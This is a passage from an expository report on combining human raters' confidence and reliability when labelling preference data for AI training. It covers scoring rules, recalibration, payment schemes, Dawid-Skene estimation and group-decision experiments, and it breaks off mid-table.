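Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when her report r equals her belief p, so she gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting honestly. If her belief is 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.25 by reporting 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking scores don't reward honest reports. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, a rater who was 70% sure would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. She would do best to claim certainty whenever she thought she was more likely right than wrong.

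The Brier score rewards discrimination as well as calibration. Of the two equally accurate raters in the introduction, the one who always said 70% would score 0.21 (lower is better), and the one who said 90% on half the pairs and 50% on the rest would score 0.17. Even if the second rater overstated her confidence as 99% and 75%, she would score 0.205, still slightly better than the first. Developers can apply the same score to AI raters. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used it as a training reward to improve the calibration of an AI model's confidence.

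The list of bets in the dot experiment came from this score. A student who chose the bet for a report of r received 10 − 10(1 − r)² euro cents if she was right and 10 − 10r² if she was wrong. A report of 50% therefore paid 7.5 cents whether she was right or wrong, which appeals to people who dislike risk. Massoni and colleagues think this explains the many reports of 50%, but not the many reports of 100%. The incentive to report accurately was also weak, because a student who believed 70% and reported 80% lost only a tenth of a cent on average.

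### Recalibrating on gold questions

A developer can convert raters' confidence reports afterwards instead of changing how raters report. The developer mixes gold questions into the ordinary work, records the confidence and correctness of each answer to them, and fits a curve that maps reported confidence to the share of answers that were correct. The developer then uses the curve to convert each new report before calculating its weight.

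A logistic fit uses a curve with only two parameters:

log-odds of corrected confidence = a + b × log-odds of reported confidence

A value of b below 1 pulls extreme reports towards the middle, and the value of a shifts all reports up or down. With a = 0.11 and b = 0.23, for example, a report of 60% becomes 55%, 90% becomes 65% and 99% becomes 76%. Reports of 100% have infinite log-odds, so the developer has to replace them with something like 99% before fitting.

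Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher reported confidence should never receive a lower corrected value. It starts with the observed share of correct answers at each confidence level. If a level has a lower share than the one below it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined share. It repeats this until the values no longer fall as confidence rises. The table shows an invented example with 20 gold answers at each level.

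| Reported confidence | Right out of 20 | Corrected confidence | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11 | 55% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 14 | 65% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 12 | 65% | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 13 | 65% | 2.20 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 18 | 90% | Infinite | 2.20 |

Raters were right more often when they said they were 70% sure than when they said 80%, so the method merged the two levels into one, with 26 of 40 answers right. Real data have such reversals too. In the dot experiment, accuracy did not rise steadily with confidence under any of the three methods.

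Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data than a logistic fit. With 20 answers at a confidence level, an observed share correct of 65% has a standard error of about 11 points. Histogram binning is simpler. It replaces the reports in each range with the share of those answers that were correct, and it doesn't merge ranges. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) used this method to correct the overconfidence of AI preference models, setting aside half of each dataset to do so. Few developers could collect that many gold answers from each human rater, but developers could fit one curve to all raters and adjust it for each person as her record grows.

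Wu and colleagues tried to correct raters' stated confidence without gold questions. For each rater and confidence level, they counted how often other raters chose the same label, and treated agreement as a sign of reliability. On tweets about vaccines, the correction raised the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 74.5 to 75.2. On articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation, it lowered the score from 71.1 to 70.4. The second dataset had more categories and confidence levels but fewer examples, so there was less overlap for estimating reliability. Results also varied a lot between test runs, so these 0.7-point changes in opposite directions are weak evidence that the correction helps or hurts. They acknowledge that the method also fails when poor raters agree with each other.

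Capping the weights is a protection that takes less work, and the gold answers can be used to set the cap. If reports of 100% are right 87% of the time, as in the dot experiment, the cap should be about 1.9. But two colleagues who are each 75% reliable could then outvote a rater who knows the answer. A cap also doesn't correct overconfidence below it. For example, a limit of 95% would not change A's mistaken 90%, so the verdict would still be wrong.

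A recalibration curve that preserves the order of a rater's confidence reports cannot improve their discrimination, which is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. In the dot experiment, if a correct and an incorrect answer by the same student are picked at random, the correct one has the higher confidence only about two times in three, counting ties as half.

Meyen and colleagues (2025) replace each confidence report with the observed accuracy at that level, which leaves only how well the reports distinguish right judgements from wrong ones. They then measure how much information the reports carry. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. For raters who are right 70% of the time, a judgement with constant confidence carries 0.12 bits, while one from a rater who knows when she is guessing can carry 0.4 bits. Recalibration lets a developer use the information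 in the reports correctly, but it cannot add to that information.

### Paying raters to admit doubt

Raters often earn a fixed amount per answer, so they have no reason to admit that they are guessing. Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule that makes it worthwhile for raters to skip a question when their confidence is below a threshold T. The payment depends on a few gold questions hidden among the rest. Each correct answer to a gold question multiplies the payment by 1/T, skipping one leaves the payment unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

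In the paper's example, T is 0.5, there are three gold questions, and the payment starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents. A threshold of 0.5 would be useless for comparing two responses, since even a guess is right half the time. With T = 0.75 and the same maximum, the payment starts at about 34 cents and rises to 45, 60 and 80.

The rule works because answering multiplies the rater's expected payment by p/T, where p is her confidence. With T = 0.75, the factor is 1.2 if she is 90% sure and 0.8 if she is 60% sure. She gains by answering only when p is above T. She does not know which questions are gold, so the same reasoning applies to all of them.

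Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule encourages honest skipping and also satisfies a condition they call "no free lunch", that a rater whose attempted gold answers are all wrong gets the minimum payment. A rater whose confidence is exactly T has to be indifferent between answering and skipping:

T × payment if right + (1 − T) × payment if wrong = payment if skipped

If the minimum payment is zero, a rater who gets one gold question wrong and skips another gets nothing, because every answer she attempted is wrong. By the equation, the average of what she would get for answering the second question correctly or incorrectly must then also be zero. Payments can't be negative, so both payments must be zero. One wrong answer therefore cancels the whole payment, even when another is right, and repeating the argument extends this to any number of questions.

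The rule also pays guessers very little. With three two-option gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, someone who guesses every answer earns 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents if the developer paid separately for each correct answer.

A second version of the rule asks raters for their level of confidence. Suppose a developer wants raters to skip questions when they are less than 60% confident, say "moderately sure" between 60% and 85%, and say "absolutely sure" above that. Shah and Zhou's formulas allow multipliers of 1.33 for a correct "absolutely sure" answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 1.21 for a correct "moderately sure" answer and 0.68 for a wrong one. At 85% confidence, both levels multiply the expected payment by 1.13, so a rater should switch between them at that point.

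Shah and Zhou tested both versions on nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs. Each task had 35 people in each of three conditions. The error rate among attempted answers was much lower with either new rule than with ordinary payment, at a similar or lower cost. In the multiple-choice tasks, when raters could skip questions, majority votes also had fewer errors in most cases, often half as many or fewer.

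The researchers call these experiments preliminary and doubt that people fully understood the payments after a few tasks. The ordinary condition also had no skip button, so the results don't separate the improvement due to the money from the improvement due to letting people say they weren't sure. A developer could easily test this by adding the button without changing the pay. The rule also depends on raters judging their own confidence accurately. An overconfident rater will answer questions she should skip and earn less, but she will improve only if she learns why.

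### Payment when nobody knows the answer

Gold questions need one right answer, which many comparisons of chatbot responses don't have. A developer might instead score a rater's confidence against the majority's choice. The rater would then be reporting the probability that other raters agree with her, so if she spotted an error that most people miss, she would have to report low confidence or lose money.

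Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that use other raters' answers more carefully. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents one for pairwise comparisons, including those used in RLHF. It assumes that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as strongly, so answers about related pairs carry information about one another. The rule combines a bonus and a penalty based on such answers. Each rater then does best by answering honestly if the others do, and raters earn more when all are honest than when all share any other strategy.

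That guarantee depends on what raters believe and want. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to AI models, says it is unrealistic to assume that all participants start with the same expectations, and calls this assumption the biggest barrier to practical use. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), also about AI models, cites a proof that a rule that collects only answers cannot guarantee strict honesty if participants can start with any expectations. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) adds that the usual guarantees cover only people who care about their average payment, not those who dislike risk.

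Newer rules are meant to remove that last weakness. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) proposes paying raters according to how many pairs they rank in the same order as another rater. Under a broad class of models of how people form rankings, a rater is at least as likely to reach any given payment by being honest as by being dishonest. But the evidence so far consists of proofs, simulated data and a test on a dataset of sushi preferences. These rules also pay for honest comparisons, not for calibrated confidence, so a developer would still have no basis for correcting a reported confidence of 90%.

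Having an expert check a few answers may motivate raters better than an elaborate payment rule. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analysed a simple scheme in which an expert checks a random share of the work. Raters earn a reward for matching the expert on the checked items and a fixed payment on the rest. The scheme gave stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction rules while using fewer expert checks. In AI training, each check would also supply a gold answer for recalibration.

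## Estimating each rater's reliability from past judgements

A developer who wants to give better raters more weight needs a record of how reliable each rater is. This record can come from gold questions, agreement with other raters, or repeated questions that show whether a rater answers consistently. Some models combine this record with raters' stated confidence.

### Scoring experts on gold questions

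Risk analysts use gold questions to weight experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed their method, the classical model, in the late 1980s, and analysts have since applied it to nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. The experts state how uncertain they are, and their weights depend on how well those statements match the known answers.

For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. She does the same for a set of gold questions from her field. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal gold question has an answer that nobody knows yet but that will become known later, so experts have to estimate the answer instead of remembering it.

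The calibration score is a p-value. It is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit the gold answers as badly as this expert did, or worse. With 20 gold questions, about one true answer should fall below the expert's low values, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above. The score compares these expected shares p with the observed shares s:

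calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s log(s/p))

Here N is the number of questions and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. If 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true answers fall in the four ranges, in order, the expert scores 0.62. If the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, she scores 0.006. Raising the number of answers in the two outer ranges from four to eight therefore cuts her score by a factor of about 100.

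The information score measures how narrow her ranges are compared with a broad reference range. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. As *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* explains, the information score changes much more slowly than the calibration score, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. In one version of the model, the information score is specific to each question, so an expert gets more weight on questions where she gives a narrow range. That version combines between-rater and within-rater weighting.

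The information score would also separate the two well-calibrated raters in the introduction. A similar product would favour the rater whose confidence varied, because that rater's reports carry 0.27 bits of information on average, compared with 0.12 for the rater who always said 70%. But the classical model doesn't correct raters' reports, so an overconfident rater with good discrimination would still get little or no weight unless the developer recalibrated her reports first.

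### Performance weights against equal weights

Weights usually perform well on the questions used to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. Tests on held-out questions are more informative, and the early ones were less favourable. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen found performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. They add that *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) extended this kind of test to 40 studies and found that the weighted combination performed worse out of sample.

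Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the gold questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over all such splits. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi repeated the test in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), using 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies.

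The result is statistically strong, but the combinations were scored on the product of calibration and information, which the weights are designed to favour. Equal weights had a better average calibration score, 0.54 against 0.43. The performance-weighted combinations scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. Their advantage was larger in studies where they gave all the weight to a single expert. Cooke co-wrote both papers, so a test by researchers with no stake in the method would be valuable.

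Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. The error of a plain average of the experts' middle values was typically 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times that of an equally weighted combination of the experts' full distributions. The weights themselves therefore account for a factor of only about 1.13, and this comparison used the same questions that set the weights. Most of the improvement came from asking experts how uncertain they were and combining their full distributions. For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle values averaged 533, while both combinations of their full distributions had middle values close to the true answer of 200.

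The same study gives some evidence that reliability is a lasting trait. If experts differed only by luck, shuffling their answers among a panel's members would leave the spread of scores about the same. Cooke and colleagues found that scores varied far more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones. This shows that some experts do better across a set of questions, but not that they would still do better months later or in another subject.

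### What gold questions miss

One difficulty with using gold questions to assess people who rate chatbot responses is that each rater must answer many of them. If a rater is right three times in four, a developer needs about 290 gold answers from her to estimate her accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. A new rater may leave before she has answered that many.

The other difficulty is that gold questions tend to be easy, because developers choose pairs on which experts agree. Suppose two raters each get 95% of the gold questions right, but on ordinary pairs one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. A developer relying on the gold questions would give both raters a log-odds weight of 2.94, when the right weights are 1.39 and 0.41. Questions like those the World Health Organization study describes would help, such as asking raters whether a program works before anyone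 has run it.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate raters' reliability without gold answers. Their original problem involved several doctors who had examined the same patients. The method starts by estimating the right answers from the votes. It then uses those estimates to work out how reliable each rater is, and uses the reliabilities to improve the estimates of the answers. It repeats these last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

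The Dawid-Skene model describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each verdict for each true answer. The model can therefore account for raters who are lenient or who choose "tie" whenever the decision is difficult. Huang and colleagues write out the model for preference votes with three options (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and use it in a training method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization.

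The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the maximization step, it fills in each rater's matrix from the current estimates of the truth:

P(she says k when the truth is t) = (sum of P(truth is t) over items where she said k) / (sum of P(truth is t) over all items she judged)

It also updates the base rate, which is the average probability of each true answer. In the expectation step, it applies Bayes' theorem to each item:

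P(truth is t) ∝ base rate of t × product over raters of P(her verdict when the truth is t)

Suppose three raters judge whether each of six answers is right or wrong. The algorithm can start by estimating the probability that each answer is right as the share of raters who voted "right" on it.

| Answer | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Starting probability of "right" | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
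| 1 | Right | Right | Right | 100% | 93% |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 33% | 10% |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 33% | 29% |

The starting probabilities add up to 3, so the algorithm expects three right answers and three wrong ones. Rater B said "right" on answers 1, 2, 3 and 6, whose probabilities add up to 2.67. Her estimated chance of approving a right answer is therefore 2.67/3 = 0.89. The same calculation for wrong answers gives her full matrix:

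| Rater B | Says "right" | Says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Answer is wrong | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Rater B is lenient, so her "right" multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 0.89/0.44 = 2, while her "wrong" divides them by 5. Rater A's verdict multiplies or divides the odds by 3.5. Rater C's "right" multiplies them by 2 and her "wrong" divides them by only 1.4. A and B judged answer 2 right and C judged it wrong, so after one round the odds are 3.5 × 2/1.4 = 5, or a probability of 83%. Answers 4 and 6 were also split 2 to 1, but the majority verdict now has a probability of 90% on answer 4 and 71% on answer 6.

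### When agreement misleads

After further rounds on these six answers, the algorithm converges on an estimate that B never makes a mistake. It then labels answer 6 right, although A and C both said it was wrong, and treats C's votes as evidence for the opposite verdict. Each round makes the observed votes more probable under the model, but with only six answers, a very good fit can arise by chance. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) describes items with three or fewer labels as a challenging case for methods like this, and public preference datasets are close to that limit. If only two raters ever judge the same pairs, their disagreements can't show which of them is wrong.

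The algorithm can also misjudge raters when most of them make the same kind of mistake, and more data would not fix this. Suppose the six answers are pieces of code, and C is a programmer while A and B go by how convincing the explanations sound. Answers 2 and 3 sound convincing but don't run, and answer 4 is clumsy but works. C could then be right on all six, A on three and B on two. The algorithm ranks them in the reverse order because it treats C's disagreement with the others as error. Adding more raters like A and B would increase the algorithm's confidence in this ranking.

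Starting from the majority vote assumes that raters are mostly right. Without that assumption, the votes fit equally well if every verdict is reversed and good raters are treated as bad ones. Relying on this assumption is a serious limitation in the situation AISI describes, where the model knows more than its raters. A few items with known (gold) answers can help. The developer fixes their probabilities at 0% or 100% in every round, so C can gain a high weight by judging them correctly.

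Crowd-BT, a model from 2013, adapts the idea to pairwise comparisons. It gives each rater a number η, the probability that she follows the true ordering instead of reversing it, and adds this to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A) = η × sigmoid(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η) × sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

At a reward gap of 3, a rater with η = 1 prefers A 95% of the time. With η = 0.8 she does so 77% of the time, and with η = 0.5 her choices are random and have no effect on the estimated rewards. Crowd-BT estimates the rewards and each rater's η together. It can compare raters who judged different pairs, as long as the same responses appear in several comparisons. In RLHF data most responses appear in only one pair, so a developer would need a reward model to connect the pairs.

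### Checking raters against themselves

A developer can also show a rater the same pair twice. This needs no gold answer and no second rater. If a rater is right with probability p each time, and her second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, the chance that her two answers match is

s = p² + (1 − p)²

How often a rater gives the same answer when she judges a pair twice puts an upper limit on her accuracy, but doesn't show that she is accurate. A rater with an 80% chance of being right on every pair would match her own earlier answer 68% of the time, and a rater who matches herself only 68% of the time can't be right on more than 80% of pairs. She could be right on far fewer. A rater who always picks the longer response, for example, matches herself every time, even if the longer response is often worse.

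Ghafouri and colleagues propose several ways to measure a rater's consistency. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two responses, or compare a rater's answers to different questions about the same value. For routine work, they suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, repeating 5% of a $5,000 rating job costs an extra $250.

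Researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100, one rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 136 pairs of similar items on which a rater's scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 44 of these pairs had exactly the same prompt, response and model, so some of the other differences may be reasonable reactions to different responses.

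In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The dataset contained three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The paper's most prominent result, that 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm changed without the inconsistent raters, did not come from repeated or reworded items. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

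inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of her scores

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. This is only a rough measure of unreliability, because even a careful rater should give very different scores to a mild and an extreme prompt on the same theme.

The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper does not show how these counts lead to 18.6%. If there were 150 prompts, the 17 changes would be 11.3%, and the two counts together would be 18.7%. The published percentage may therefore combine both comparisons, and the effect of removing the less consistent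 raters may be smaller.

Filtering may also change a verdict without improving it. The more consistent raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so filtering for consistency also selects stricter raters. If the lenient raters have a different view of harm, the filter removes that view from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

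Their data also raise doubts about giving each rater a single weight. In a statistical model of the inconsistency scores, lasting differences between raters accounted for only about 11% of the unexplained variance, while differences between themes accounted for about 51%. Age, education, politics and similar traits barely predicted the scores. Cooke's experts, by contrast, did show lasting differences, though the two studies measured different things. Giving each rater a separate weight for each theme might work better, but each weight would have to be estimated from only part of an already short record.

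### Adding stated confidence to the estimate

A model can combine a rater's record with her stated confidence. *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores* (Oyama, Baba and colleagues, 2013) extends Dawid-Skene to include whether a rater reported high or low confidence in each judgement. The model estimates each rater's confusion matrix and how often she reports high confidence for each combination of true answer and verdict. It learns these rates in the same two alternating steps as Dawid-Skene, without gold questions.

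Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time, and says "sure" on 60% of her correct judgements and 30% of her mistakes. The odds that a "sure" judgement is correct are (0.7 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.3) = 4.7, and the odds for an "unsure" one are (0.7 × 0.4)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 1.3. Another rater with the same accuracy says "sure" 95% of the time whether she is right or wrong. Her odds are 2.3 whether she says "sure" or "unsure", so they depend only on her accuracy. Calculating the odds this way both recalibrates each rater's confidence and weights raters relative to one another.

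Oyama and colleagues tested one version with separate confidence rates for each rater and another with shared rates for all raters. In the first experiment, 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk named the birds in ten photographs, choosing between two options each time, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Raters with higher average confidence tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.455), but many were clearly overconfident or underconfident. The researchers counted a confidence report as "high" if it was above that rater's median.

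With 50 raters per photograph, majority vote was as accurate as any of the models. With five or ten raters, both confidence models were more accurate than majority vote and ordinary Dawid-Skene, and with five, the version with separate rates was the most accurate by a wide margin. In the second experiment, 42 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site answered 120 yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Majority vote again matched the confidence models when each question had ten answers. With about five answers per question, the version with shared rates was the most accurate, followed by the version with separate rates.

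The researchers suggest that separate rates helped less in the second experiment because raters' average confidence varied less. That explanation is doubtful, because splitting each rater's reports at her own median had already removed most differences in average confidence. The difference between the experiments may also be due to chance, since the first used only ten photographs, and the version with separate rates had to estimate six numbers for each rater from her ten answers.

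These experiments used people's stated confidence on questions with correct answers, and they measured the accuracy of the combined labels, not the performance of an AI system trained on them. Under these conditions, stated confidence helped most with about five raters per item, which is close to what preference datasets have. The resulting probabilities need care when used as soft labels. They tend to be too extreme because the model sets its starting probability for each item from the share of raters who chose each answer, then counts the same votes again.

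## Experiments on confidence-weighted group decisions

In experiments by Oyama and colleagues, using people's stated confidence improved the combined labels when about five people answered each question. Psychologists have tested the same idea on groups who meet and talk, mostly using tasks where the researchers control how much each person can know. Participants either express their confidence in conversation or mark it on a scale. None of these experiments involved training an AI system, so they are relevant only to the step before training, when several judgements are combined into one.

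### Pairs looking for a faint signal

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two displays of six striped patches in quick succession, each for 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each partner privately chose the display they thought contained the odd patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer, and then learned which display was correct.

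The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, which is how sharply her choices shift towards the correct display as the odd patch becomes easier to see. They measured each pair's sensitivity in the same way from its joint answers, and compared the results with four models of what partners tell each other. The table gives each model's formula and its prediction for the pair's sensitivity as a multiple of the stronger partner's.

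| What the partners do | Pair's sensitivity | Equally sensitive partners | Weaker partner at 80% of the stronger | At 40% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share only their choices and toss a coin when they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Learn who is better and follow her | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share their confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
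| Share what they saw and how reliable their eyesight is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

In the confidence model, each partner has an impression x of the difference in contrast between the two displays, with noise of typical size σ. Her confidence depends on the ratio x/σ. The pair adds the two ratios and chooses the display that the sum favours. The signal in the sum is proportional to 1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂. Each ratio contributes noise of size 1, so the noise in the sum has size √2. Sensitivity s is proportional to 1/σ, so the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

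According to this model, a pair does better than its stronger partner only if the weaker partner's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 0.4, times the stronger partner's. For example, if the stronger partner is right on 90% of displays at a given level of difficulty, the weaker one has to be right on at least 70% of them. If the stronger partner is right on 75%, the weaker one has to be right on at least 61%.

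In the first experiment, 15 pairs of partners with similar ability were more sensitive together than their better partners were alone. That ruled out the first two models in the table, but the other two make nearly the same predictions for similar partners. To tell them apart, Bahrami and colleagues ran a second experiment with 11 pairs and secretly added noise to one or both partners' displays on randomly chosen trials. When both displays were equally noisy, the pairs still did better than their better partner alone. When only one was noisy, the benefit disappeared, and most pairs with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 did worse than the better partner alone.

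The confidence model predicts that the pair's sensitivity, as a multiple of the stronger partner's, is 0.71 plus 0.71 times the sensitivity ratio. The best-fitting line in the second experiment was 0.74 plus 0.60 times the ratio. On that line, the pair outperforms its stronger partner when the ratio is above 0.43, which is close to the predicted threshold.

Two further experiments separated the effects of discussion and feedback. In 14 pairs, partners could see each other's choices but not discuss them. These pairs did no better than their better member, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial. Another 11 pairs could talk but never learned the correct answers, and they still did better than their better member. This suggests that using raters' confidence in each judgement can improve pooled ratings even without gold questions, as long as the raters are similarly able.

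*Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* found a similar benefit in 34 pairs of adolescents. Younger pairs were on average 1.13 times as sensitive as their better partner, and older pairs 1.25 times. Given how similar the partners were, the confidence model predicts 1.20 and 1.24.

### Why a weak partner does damage

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains that, in the confidence model, partners express the strength of their evidence and its reliability together, as a single ratio, and the listener cannot separate the two. Because of this limit on what partners communicate, the model does not conflict with the log-odds rule, under which a weak vote with the right weight never harms the group.

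Even if the weaker partner sees only noise, her impressions vary, so the ratio x/σ is sometimes large by chance. If she didn't know how faint the signals were, she could reasonably use the normal curve to convert this ratio to a probability. She would then report 75% confidence on average but be right only half the time. The stronger partner can't tell that this 75% is less reliable than her own.

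This is a calibration error, so a developer who knew each person's record could correct it. Weighting each impression by 1/σ², as in the rule for numerical ratings, gives the last formula in the table. The pair then never does worse than its better partner. But one fixed weight per person would not have helped in the second experiment, because the noise switched between partners at random.

*Does interaction matter?* tested whether a simple rule based on confidence could replace discussion. The rule was as accurate as discussion when partners were similarly reliable, but less accurate when their reliability differed. The researchers concluded that people consider how credible each other's confidence is when they talk. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that two people can still do better than one when they never interact.

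*The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes a variant in which partners conveyed their confidence through a non-verbal system that the researchers supplied, which resembles a rating form. Pairs of unequal ability no longer did worse than their better member, but pairs of equal ability gained less than they did from free conversation. A fixed scale may therefore be safer when a developer doesn't know how much the raters differ in ability.

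### Giving everyone an equal say

People could avoid some of this damage by listening less to weaker partners, but they tend not to. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) examined how partners weight each other's opinions in a similar visual task. In the experiment, 98 men in Denmark, Iran and China worked in pairs, with 256 trials per pair (Medical Xpress, *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions*, 2015). Each man privately chose an answer and stated his confidence. When the two disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, made the final decision.

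The stronger partners were right in about 70% of disagreements and the weaker partners in about 30%. Yet the stronger partners adopted the weaker partner's answer more than 40% of the time, and the weaker partners adopted the stronger partner's answer only about half the time. The bias persisted when the men could see how well each of them was doing, when the researchers secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner, and when correct decisions earned money. The researchers found no significant differences between the countries.

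The press account's 30% figure for how often a stronger partner should give way is only a rough benchmark. He should never give way if he knows only their long-run accuracy, but should do so 30% of the time if he can tell from their confidence exactly when his partner is right. Giving way at random in 40% of disagreements would reduce his accuracy on them from 70% to 54%. The real loss was probably smaller, since he could use their stated confidence as a partial guide.

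Raters who discuss their answers could show the same bias, even if they knew each other's scores on gold questions. A developer can avoid this by collecting ratings separately and calculating the weights from them. The standard practice of counting every judgement equally builds the same assumption, that raters are equally reliable, into the training data.

### Groups of three with separate evidence

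With two people, the log-odds rule follows the more confident one. In a group of three, two less confident members can outvote the most confident one. Meyen and colleagues tested groups of this size in the coin experiment described earlier. The 21 students formed seven groups, and each group completed 12 trials.

The three students in each group sat at separate laptops and watched different sequences of 11 to 13 red and blue disks. All three sequences came from the same imaginary coin, which was either fair or biased to produce 60% red disks. Each student privately decided whether the coin was fair or biased and marked her confidence. The group then talked, usually for less than two minutes, and gave a joint answer and confidence. The students' individual votes were independent because they had seen different disks and answered before talking.

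The researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched the answer that all the disks together best supported. Real groups were correct in 76.2% of trials (64 of 84), as was the confidence-weighted majority vote calculated from the private answers. A simple majority vote was correct in 66.7% (56 of 84).

Half of the trials used sequences that Meyen and colleagues had designed so that the two voting rules should disagree. In one of these, one student's evidence justified 76% confidence that the coin was biased, while the evidence given to each of the other two justified only 51% confidence that it was fair. The best group answer was "biased", with 75% confidence, but a simple majority would say "fair". Such cases are probably less common in ordinary rating work, so the gain of 9.5 percentage points likely overstates what a developer would see. The gain was also measured in only seven groups.

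The real groups were as accurate as the weighted vote, but they did not weight their members exactly as the rule prescribes. The researchers estimated this departure by raising each log-odds weight to a power β, where 1 gives the full rule and 0 gives a simple majority. The average estimate was 0.67, at which one 90% vote outweighs only three opposing 60% votes instead of five.

This agrees with the equality bias, but the evidence is weak. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of parameters, a model with β fixed at 1 explained the data about as well as one with β free to vary. The groups clearly used confidence, because a model with β fixed at 0 fitted much worse.

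Groups were also less confident than their members' reports justified. When the members' votes implied a joint confidence of 90%, even after the adjustment for more equal weights, the fitted model predicts that the group would report only about 76%. A developer who wanted a soft label would therefore do better to calculate it from the members' separate reports than to ask the group for one.

### A survival task where confidence did not help

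*Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation with complex information integration* (Hamada, Nakayama and Saiki, 2020) tested confidence weighting on a task that depends more on knowledge and reasoning. In the study, 119 students imagined that they had crash-landed on the moon and had to walk 200 miles to another ship. Each student ranked 15 items, such as water, a star map and a box of matches, by usefulness, and rated their confidence in each item's rank from 1 to 5. The students then formed 25 groups of four or five, and each group agreed on a joint ranking.

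The researchers combined the private rankings with a Borda count, in which an item gets 15 points for each first place, 14 for each second place and so on. In the confidence-weighted version, a student's points for an item counted more if she was surer of that ranking. A ranking's error score was the total number of places by which it differed from a ranking by NASA experts.

| Method | Average error |
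|---|---|
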